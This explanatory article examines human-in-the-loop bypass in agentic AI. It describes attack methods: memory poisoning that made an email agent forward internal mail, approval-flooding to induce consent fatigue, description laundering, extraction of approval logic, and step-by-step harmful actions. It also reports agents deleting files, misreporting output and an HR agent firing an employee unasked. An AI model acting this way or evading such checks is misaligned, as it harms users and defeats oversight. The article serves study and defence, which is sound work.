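# Human-in-the-loop bypass in Microsoft's taxonomy of agentic AI failure modes

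## What is human-in-the-loop bypass?

Human-in-the-loop bypass happens when an attacker gets an AI agent's harmful action past a human approval step, either because the step never stops the agent or because the person approves the action. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending email or running commands, as well as producing text. Many agents must wait for a person's approval before they take certain actions. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before others do, named the failure and included it in a taxonomy published in April 2025. In June 2026, the team reported that its testers had exploited this failure more consistently than any other.

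### An email agent that has to ask

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant that manages their mailbox to answer a client's question. The assistant's language model reads the thread, writes a reply and issues a tool call. A tool call is the instruction an agent sends to a program or service, together with its arguments, which here are the recipient, the text and any attachment. With no checkpoint, the mail program sends the message at once. With a human-in-the-loop (HitL) control, the software holds the tool call and shows the worker an approval prompt, which asks whether to allow or deny the action. Microsoft (2025) cites a simple example in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to approve the text and press "send".

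The main security reason for such a checkpoint is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. A language model receives the user's request and the material it works on as a single text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Anyone who can email the worker can therefore try to instruct the worker's agent, in text the worker may never see. Microsoft calls this indirect form cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA). Much of the influence that outside text has on a model is harmless, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking the user's data or acting in the user's name without the user's intent.

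Some layers of Microsoft's defences make injections less likely to work, some detect them, and some limit the damage when one succeeds. User consent is in the last group, and Microsoft relies on it for possible impacts that it cannot sufficiently detect or mitigate by other means. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guidance page for developers, describes checking risky actions with the user as "the last line of defense", which means the person at the approval prompt is supposed to catch what every other layer has missed.

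In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe a Red Team experiment with an email assistant that they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and equipped with a memory. They planted a malicious instruction in that memory by sending a single ordinary-looking email. In 4 of 10 test cases, the assistant later forwarded internal messages to an outside address. The other attempts failed because the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the team told it to do so routinely, the attack's success rate rose above 80%. The assistant did its other work normally, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A checkpoint on outgoing mail would have given a person the chance to stop the messages, though that person might still have let them through.

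### How Microsoft made the taxonomy

The April 2025 taxonomy came from a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and work out the consequences of each. Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside practitioners who build agents and consulted teams across Microsoft, including its research division and Office of Responsible AI. They also reviewed code and threat models and tested existing systems by trying to make them fail. Microsoft's launch post describes the same process but first lists failures that the Red Team had found in the company's own agents. Neither document gives the number of interviews or of systems tested. The launch post says the taxonomy is grounded in "concrete and realistic failures", but a year later Microsoft described the first version as largely forward-looking, so the scenarios attached to the entries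 are best read as informed predictions.

The taxonomy sorts 27 failure modes along two axes. The first separates security from safety. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by letting an attacker change what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure concerns the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, as when one group of users gets worse service than another. The second axis separates novel failures, which only agents can have, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

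Microsoft's taxonomy lists human-in-the-loop bypass as an existing security failure, in the same cell as XPIA and memory poisoning. Pete Bryan, who led the work, still included it when he named four of the "more immediate challenges" to the journalist Robert Lemos (*AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, 2025). Only one of the four, agent compromise, comes from the novel column. The problem is older than language models. Bryan and colleagues note that software has long struggled to obtain meaningful consent, and they point to research on cookie banners and to "MFA fatigue", in which an attacker who already has a password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one.

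### The 2025 entry and its neighbours

Bryan and colleagues define human-in-the-loop bypass as a failure in which a threat actor "exploits a logic flaw or human flaw" in the approval process. The attacker either uses a logic flaw to get around the control or uses a human flaw to get the user to approve a malicious action. The term covers two very different events, since nobody sees a prompt in the first case, while in the second the user sees one and clicks "allow".

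Microsoft's taxonomy predicts greater risk from HitL bypass because autonomous agents will have fewer HitL controls than most present systems. Developers will keep them for high-value actions, or will ask only once for each combination of agent and action. Each remaining control will then protect more, so bypassing it will do more damage. Asking once gives the agent standing permission for all later actions of that kind. If the office worker allows the email agent to send one message and the software applies that approval to every later message, a single mistaken click lets the agent keep sending email without asking again.

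In the taxonomy's sample scenario, an attacker uses a flaw in the agent's logic to make it attempt a malicious action many times. The user receives so many approval requests that they grow tired of them and approve the action. Security researchers call this loss of attention consent fatigue, or approval fatigue.

The argument for increased risk assumes agents that seldom request approval, but the scenario depends on an agent that requests it constantly. These are partly compatible, because a checkpoint that covers only one kind of action will still produce a hundred prompts if an attacker triggers that action a hundred times. But this works only if the software requests approval each time. If one approval covers later actions too, the prompts stop after the first "yes", and the attacker needs only a moment's carelessness, not fatigue. The entry therefore describes two designs with different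 weaknesses, and a remedy for one, such as fewer prompts, may do nothing for the other or make it worse.

Three other entries are closely related. "Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent" is a safety failure that can occur without an attacker. In Bryan and colleagues' example, an agent needs approval before it sends email. It decides to send a sensitive document to several addresses, but its approval prompt asks only whether it may send an email, and doesn't name the recipients or describe the contents. The user agrees, and the document reaches people who should not have it. The checkpoint worked, and the user may have read every word of the prompt, but the prompt left out information needed for the decision. Better prompts would not always help, because people in an organisation that has handed a task over to agents may lose the knowledge to judge such a request even with all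 the facts.

"Agent flow manipulation" is a novel security failure in which an attacker interferes with the order in which a system of agents does its work, for instance by making one agent produce a word that the surrounding software treats as a signal to stop. The whitepaper lists bypassing a security control among the possible results. If that control is a human approval step, the attack fits both entries, because flow manipulation describes the attacker's method and human-in-the-loop bypass describes the safeguard defeated. Most cases of flow manipulation involve no human reviewer.

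The third is "excessive agency", in which an agent with too much scope goes beyond what anyone expected of it. In the whitepaper's example, a manager asks a personnel agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without consulting the manager. This is a different design fault from human-in-the-loop bypass, because no attacker takes part and there is no approval step to bypass.

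OWASP, a nonprofit-led community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, divides these failures differently. Its 2026 list for agents has a category called "human–agent trust exploitation", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises as the abuse of a user's trust to obtain unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. The category covers the human half of Microsoft's entry but not the logic flaws, and it also covers deception unrelated to approvals. The overlap is not a coincidence, because Bryan and a Red Team colleague sat on the expert board that reviewed the list.

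The 2025 entry assumes a threat actor, so it does not apply when a user approves an agent's mistake without checking it and no attacker is involved, however bad the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) instead uses 695 documented incidents involving deployed systems to identify 12 ways in which the interaction between user and agent fails. It treats the approval checkpoint as one of the safeguards on which current practice relies, and its collection includes failures that such a checkpoint would miss. Because a threat taxonomy covers what a determined opponent might try rather than what has gone wrong in public, a developer who reads only the taxonomy could easily conclude that approval prompts matter only under attack.

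### The 2026 update

Microsoft published version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June 2026, after twelve months of Red Team attacks on deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the post that announced the new version, adds seven failure modes. Human-in-the-loop bypass was already in the first version, and the post describes it as "the most consistently exploited failure mode, at very high frequency". The testers bypassed human review by exploiting consent fatigue, manipulating systems in which the model decides whether to ask for approval, and building up to a harmful result in small steps. In several engagements, they went from an outside input to a serious outcome, such as data theft, with no human involvement after the user started the agent.

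Microsoft's new category "Capability / architecture disclosure" covers agents that reveal their internal workings, including the logic that decides when a person must be consulted. Testers often obtained such details just by asking the system. An attacker who knows this logic can identify actions that the agent will take without asking for approval.

In the 2026 update, Microsoft also makes explicit the problem of approval text written by the agent itself, which it calls "description laundering". An agent under an attacker's influence can describe a harmful action in harmless words, and the person then approves the description. The 2025 entry was vague about this. It mentions convincing the user but illustrates only fatigue, and the neighbouring entry on intelligibility concerns prompts that give too little information. The term "description laundering" appears in the 2026 advice on defences,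 which Microsoft says must resist the patterns that the Red Team observed, but not in the list of what the testers did.

This finding shows that skilled attackers get past approval steps in products people already use, and do so often enough for a team with many other methods to rank this one first. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user would approve a dangerous request. The post gives no counts or denominator and doesn't name the systems involved, so "very high frequency" could mean nine engagements out of ten or far fewer. It also doesn't separate the cases where no prompt appeared from those where somebody approved one, or state who was answering the prompts. Approvals by employees doing their normal work would be good evidence of consent fatigue, while approvals by testers playing a tired user would be much weaker evidence.

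### Four ways for approval to fail

Putting the two versions together yields four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the checkpoint fails to trigger, and the agent acts without asking a person for approval. This can result from a programming error or from a design that lets the model decide whether an action is serious enough to need approval. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* singles out this design as the critical mistake. A malicious or merely ambiguous instruction can lead the model to conclude that no review is necessary, so the approval step depends on the same judgement it is meant to check.

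In other cases the prompt appears, but the person has stopped reading it. Anthropic and Perplexity share Microsoft's concern about this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because users get into the habit of confirming and their approval no longer works as a check.

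A person who reads the prompt carefully can also be misled if it misdescribes the action, because nothing on the screen reveals the mismatch. For example, the worker sees "Send the meeting notes to the project team" while the tool call contains a different attachment and an outside address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, which use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's tendency to trust automated output.

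Finally, steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, saving a copy of a file in a shared folder and adding a guest to that folder are both routine, but together they give an outsider access to the file. A reviewer who sees one request at a time doesn't see the combined effect. If the software asks for approval only for actions that are risky on their own, it may not ask the reviewer at all.

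### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows why it matters which failure is at work. Suppose that an agent, for whatever reason, is about to carry out a harmful action. Let c be the probability that the checkpoint fires. Let a be the probability that the person approves the request on seeing the prompt, which is the unsafe approval rate: the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve. The action can go through in two ways. Either no prompt appears, with probability 1 − c, or a prompt appears and the person allows it, with probability c × a. The total is

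(1 − c) + c × a.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. With c = 0.9 and a = 0.8, the harmful action goes through with probability 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82. If engineers repair the checkpoint so that it always fires, the probability falls only to 0.80, because the person who receives the extra prompts approves four in five harmful requests. If they instead leave the checkpoint alone and cut a to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28.

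In other cases, making the checkpoint fire more often helps more than improving the reviewer. With c = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the reviewer sees half of the harmful actions and approves a tenth of those, so 55% go through. A perfect reviewer would reduce that to 50%, while a checkpoint that always fires would reduce it to 10%. In general, at least 1 − c of harmful actions go through, however careful the reviewer is. In the attacks where Microsoft's testers needed no human involvement after the start, c is 0, so the harmful action always goes through.

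Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker can make the agent try five times, and each attempt independently has a 0.28 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.81. Assuming independence simplifies a lot, since a person who has refused a strange request twice may become suspicious or tired.

The model's weak point is that it treats c and a as quantities a designer can adjust separately. The easiest way to make sure that a prompt appears before every harmful action is to show one before every action, but people who have to answer that many prompts may read them less closely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this change raises c from 0.9 to 1 but also raises a from 0.2 to 0.4. The extra prompts then make the agent less safe, because the probability that the harmful action goes through rises from 0.28 to 0.40.

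## Do people notice a dangerous request?

Most people did not notice dangerous requests in the most direct test so far, in which paid testers of a coding agent approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. This is the unsafe approval rate, a in the model above. The rate was higher in longer sessions, which supports the worry that extra prompts make people read each one less closely. The setting was artificial, though, and older research on web browsers shows that most people heed some kinds of warning.

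### Consent before agents

Bryan and colleagues cite two sources on consent, but only one concerns fatigue. The other, *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Browsing Privacy?* (Ormeño, Dao and colleagues, 2024), examines whether rejecting cookies reduces targeted advertising, which has no bearing on whether people get tired of banners.

The more relevant source, Weinert's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple login request on the first try. "Simple" means that the user only has to tap "approve" or enter a PIN, without copying a code from the login screen. An attacker can repeat the request. If each of 50 requests had the same independent 1% chance, the probability that the user accepts at least one would be about 40%. The flooding scenario in Microsoft's taxonomy could therefore work even on people whose attention never declined,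 and fatigue would improve the attacker's odds further.

People may also bring habits from one kind of prompt to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and button text that presented the decision as voluntary, made users less likely to consent. The researchers suggest that licence agreements have trained people to blindly click "accept" on dialogs that look like them. If so, some users will be inattentive from an agent's first prompt.

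Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested the popular belief that users ignore security warnings, and found it mostly wrong. They counted more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data from people who had agreed to share it with the browser makers. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software, and others concerned phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Users clicked through the warnings at these rates:

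| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Anyone who quotes only the 70.2% can make it sound as if nobody reads warnings, but most users turned back at the other five.

One likely reason for the difference is how often each warning is right. The list of malware and phishing sites that both browsers used had very few false alarms. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured server, so a user who ignores one may well be choosing sensibly. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Firefox's certificate warnings had the same weakness and two thirds of its users heeded them. Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the repetition made Chrome's users less attentive. They also calculate that up to 15 points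 of the 37-point gap could come from Chrome blocking some important sites outright, which removed cases where users would probably have heeded the warning.

The study's best evidence of fatigue comes from comparing errors within Chrome. Users clicked through the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were less than a third as common, the rate was 57.4%, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. The two errors differ in more than frequency, since an expired certificate may surprise people on a site that used to work.

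A browser shows a warning when it detects something suspicious. An agent's approval prompt usually appears before every action of a certain kind, and nearly all of those actions are harmless. In that respect, the prompt is much more like Chrome's certificate warning than the malware warnings that people heeded.

### What Claude Code's approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

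That acknowledgement matters, because the approval rate by itself says almost nothing about attention. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful and s the share of safe requests that a person approves. The overall approval rate is then

(1 − h) × s + h × a.

Suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who refuses every harmful request and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% overall. So does a reviewer who approves every harmful request but refuses about 3% of the safe ones, perhaps because they would have done the job differently. Their approval rates match even though only the first reviewer provides any protection. How a reviewer handles harmful requests can change the overall rate by no more than the share of requests that are harmful, which is one percentage point here.

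The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users push back when they have something worth reading. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic does not report how many of the plans or commands deserved rejection. The gap between 39% and 3% could arise because people paid less attention to commands or because commands were wrong less often.

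Users' settings are easier to interpret. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, which approves all later actions of one kind in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same thing. In the earlier model, these users have lowered c. Some of them may be working in disposable environments where a mistake would do little harm.

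People who switch off prompts may still be supervising the agent. An earlier Anthropic analysis, from February 2026, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be reasonable for changes to code, which a programmer can usually undo, but it works poorly for email, because the agent may send a message before the user interrupts.

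### Damage that users reported

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. The agents overwrote, deleted or leaked data, and some wiped entire drives. The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the cases.

In 80 of these, the problem was automatic approval. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting the agent do everything without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. So in most of the 105 cases, reading more carefully would not have solved the problem, because there was either no prompt to read or too little information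 in it.

Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Interruptions can also lead people to turn off a single protection for a good reason and then forget that it is off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

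The 290 reports can help show how human review fails, but they can't give a failure rate. A user who refuses a bad command in time has little reason to post about it, and nobody knows how many dangerous requests people handled correctly. Only 158 of the reports involve confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage.

It also shows that harm is much easier to notice afterwards. In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user found out, the user had noticed at once. This share is probably too high, since people who never discover a leak don't report it, but a missing folder is certainly easier to notice than the command that will delete it. By then it was often too late, and in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users could not recover some or all of what they had lost.

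### The test with 1,053 testers

Measuring directly whether people notice a dangerous request requires showing them one that is known to be dangerous and recording their answer. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

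The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. With this many participants, the overall figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

The decline from 17% to 5% looks like consent fatigue, but the post doesn't say whether the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. That matters because people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Even if fatigue explains the entire decline, it was not the testers' main problem, since they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before they had much chance to get tired. Showing them fewer prompts might have kept the detection rate at 17%, but they would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

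Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its performance did not depend on the length of the session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Both therefore caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

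The comparison leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that refused every request would score 100% on this test but be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its model blocked in the study. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the post that announced it as the new default. These problems don't invalidate the human result, but they are a reason for independent researchers to repeat the experiment.

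A bigger doubt about the human result is that the testers were not protecting their own code. Someone with nothing to lose who is paid to finish a task may approve a command they would refuse at work. Browser research had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Laboratory studies of a Firefox certificate warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, but the rate for a slightly reworded version in ordinary use was 33%. Reducing the testers' 86% in the same proportions would give 36% to 52%. This is a rough guess, but even those rates would be a poor record for what Microsoft calls the last line of defence.

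Other features of the test probably made the testers look better than they would against a real attacker. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, while an attacker would try to make a dangerous command look like part of the job.

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions with automated review. These sessions came from real work rather than an artificial setting, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The harm was also graded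 by a model. The result agrees with the experiment, but these limitations make it weak additional evidence.

### Working with a compromised agent

In Anthropic's test, the danger was visible in the prompt. A person working with a compromised agent may instead see plausible work with something wrong in it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 participants, who each completed three of nine tasks with help from agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, the agent misreported a patient's score on a depression questionnaire, and in another it leaked private information from the user's mailbox.

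Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The study counts both answers as noticing, which is generous because a vague feeling that something was off is enough. Only 2.7% also described the attack correctly when asked what had seemed wrong.

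Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The two figures would be consistent if the 8.6% refers to tasks and many people noticed the problem in only one of their three tasks. This reading would also make the result less bleak, although a person who notices one attack in three is still exposed to the others.

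The study doesn't measure unsafe approvals, because participants were judging an agent's output and had no prompt to allow or deny. Some of the manipulations were also very hard to notice. One agent added ten dollars to the price of a competing taxi service. Participants could discover this only by checking the fare elsewhere, so even those who read the output carefully could miss it. The result is most relevant to approval prompts that the agent writes itself.

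Experts did no better than other participants. With the disclaimer alone, people with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of the attacks and general users 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that specialists focus on the quality of the work and take the process behind it for granted. The paper gives no significance test for the difference, and with groups of 69 and 114 people it could easily be due to chance. But the experts also scored slightly lower in the groups that received stronger warnings. Akhawe and Felt had already found that users of Linux and of test versions of browsers, who probably have more technical skill, clicked through several kinds of warning more often. These results are weak evidence that experts do worse, but they give no sign that expertise protects people.

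Stronger warnings helped, but most people still noticed nothing. A reminder beside every response raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Correct descriptions of the attack rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes for these conditions, so the exact differences should be treated with caution. The researchers had also planted the attacks themselves, so they knew where an alert was needed, which real software may not be able to detect.

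The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For the mailbox, where checking meant reading emails closely, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Warnings could also backfire. Many participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack trusted AI agents more afterward, and some explained that the warnings had made them feel safe.

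## What should an approval prompt show?

An approval prompt should show the exact action the agent will take and how that action fits with what the user originally allowed. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of harmful requests, while those who saw a prompt designed along these lines approved 24%. Half of the requests were harmful, though, and the gain may be much smaller when nearly every request is safe.

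### Microsoft's advice

In the 2025 taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues ask developers to make sure that "the data needed to provide informed consent" exists and is available to users. They don't list those data, but their example of an email prompt that omits the recipients and contents suggests that such a prompt should show at least those two things. They also say that informed consent requires an audit trail. A prompt can't show where a file's contents came from if the software kept no record of it.

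Microsoft's 2026 update recommends stricter approval for riskier actions. It is also more specific about what a prompt should show, telling developers to split compound actions into their parts before asking for approval, so that a harmful part isn't hidden among harmless ones. Suppose the email agent asks to "finish the client handover", which involves sending a summary, sharing a folder and forwarding all future mail to an outside address. The user may agree because they want the summary sent. If the prompt lists the parts, they can see the forwarding and refuse it.

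Microsoft also wants the prompt's summary to come from the underlying tool calls, "not from the agent's own description". This is meant to stop description laundering, because software outside the agent can read the real recipient and attachment from the tool call. The same post also recommends "semantic summarization of agent-constructed descriptions", which a developer could take to mean condensing whatever the agent wrote. Developers should follow the wording about tool calls, because even an accurate summary of a false description is false.

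The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to outside programs, similarly recommends that applications show users the inputs to a tool before calling it, to prevent data leaks. The standard does not require this, and it leaves the design of the interface to developers.

An exact tool call can still be hard to understand. The uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues collected showed users the real command but not what it would do to their files. Splitting a request into separate actions helps only when a single request contains several. Microsoft's testers also succeeded with a series of separate requests that each looked harmless. A reviewer needs to see these requests together to catch the attack.

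### A permitted email with forbidden contents

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and tells it that the outside auditor should receive "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

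Nothing in the request looks wrong. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The user could find the rows by opening the attachment, but would need a reason to open it. An accurate summary of the tool call would not help, nor would splitting the request, since sending one file is already a single action. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

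The researchers' remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval interface with a monitor behind it. The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and never relies on the agent's account of them. It also tracks the ancestry of each file. If the agent makes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the ancestry L of the new file includes the ancestry of every input:

L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ).

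This rule is deliberately cautious, because it counts every input as an ancestor even if the agent copied nothing from it. In the invoice case, a legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent produced the file as well as its ancestry. If the monitor's record is incomplete, it returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

### Four design principles

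The ledger first restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, as well as whether the agent has permission for it. A specific restriction is also easier to apply than a general idea of risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

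The second principle is to bind the review to the exact action. The prompt shows the tool, file and recipient that the monitor recorded, and the software checks again if any of them changes after the review. Otherwise, the user could approve one action and the agent could carry out another. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) borrows the same rule from digital signatures and hardware wallets. A hardware wallet shows payment details on its own trusted screen because malicious software could change what an ordinary computer displays.

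The ledger also combines the pending action and the relevant history in one statement of the consequence. In the invoice case, the prompt shows that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The reviewer is left to judge whether this breaks the restriction.

Finally, every claim has to be checkable, so the statement links to the recorded events that support it. A file of totals could also be described as built from raw invoice rows, so the user has to look at the recorded step to see that the agent selected the raw rows, not totals. People don't reliably find such evidence unaided. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people overseeing an agent. They tested the code and looked at the results, but their checks never turned up the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across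 tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

### The experiment with four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments of the tool call, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier events in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log interface, but organised them according to the four principles.

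| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information. Showing the exact arguments alone, the closest match to the advice from Microsoft and the Model Context Protocol, accounted for 11.7 points. That figure probably understates the value of exact arguments against description laundering, because the experiment compared short descriptions with fuller ones rather than false descriptions with true ones.

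The benefit of organising the information is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little better. Decisions took about five seconds less than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

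The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where one might expect it to help most. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface, though with so few decisions the lack of difference could be chance. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed to explain a chain of files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account.

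But volunteers also refused more legitimate requests with the ledger (17 of 120) than with the conventional prompt (10 of 120), and their median decision took twice as long. At those speeds, answering 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The volunteers had only 12 requests to review and could spend half a minute on each, but someone who faces hundreds of prompts in a working session probably can't.

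### When harmful requests are rare

The volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, because every second request was harmful. Psychologists have found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

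Finding an object in a cluttered image is very different from reading a statement about a file, so we can't predict that the ledger's 24.2% would quadruple to 97%, which would leave almost no protection. Checking identity documents is more like approving a request, because the checker has to accept or reject each one. In *You shall not pass*, people doing this task made more errors on whichever case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, each saw only one in a whole session. Rarity may explain part of the gap between their result and the volunteers' 43.3% rate of unsafe approvals with exact arguments, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

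The ledger's trade-off also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would refuse about 3 more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Refusing a legitimate email may waste only a minute, so the ledger could still be worthwhile for actions that do serious damage. In practice, people who rarely see a harmful request would probably become more willing to approve everything, which would reduce both numbers.

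The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them half of the image at a time. Planting targets did help. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. They got better at detecting the T in those trials when the experiment added 50 trials in which a T was common and told them afterwards whether one had been there.

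Approval software could plant fake harmful requests in the same way, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, and an attacker would try to make a request that looked different from the planted ones. Each planted request would also give the user one more prompt to answer.

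### Splitting and summarising

Splitting compound actions has the same problem. Suppose a session contains 20 requests with four parts each, and one of the 80 parts is harmful. If each part gets its own prompt, the user answers 80 prompts instead of 20, and the harmful share falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 80. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

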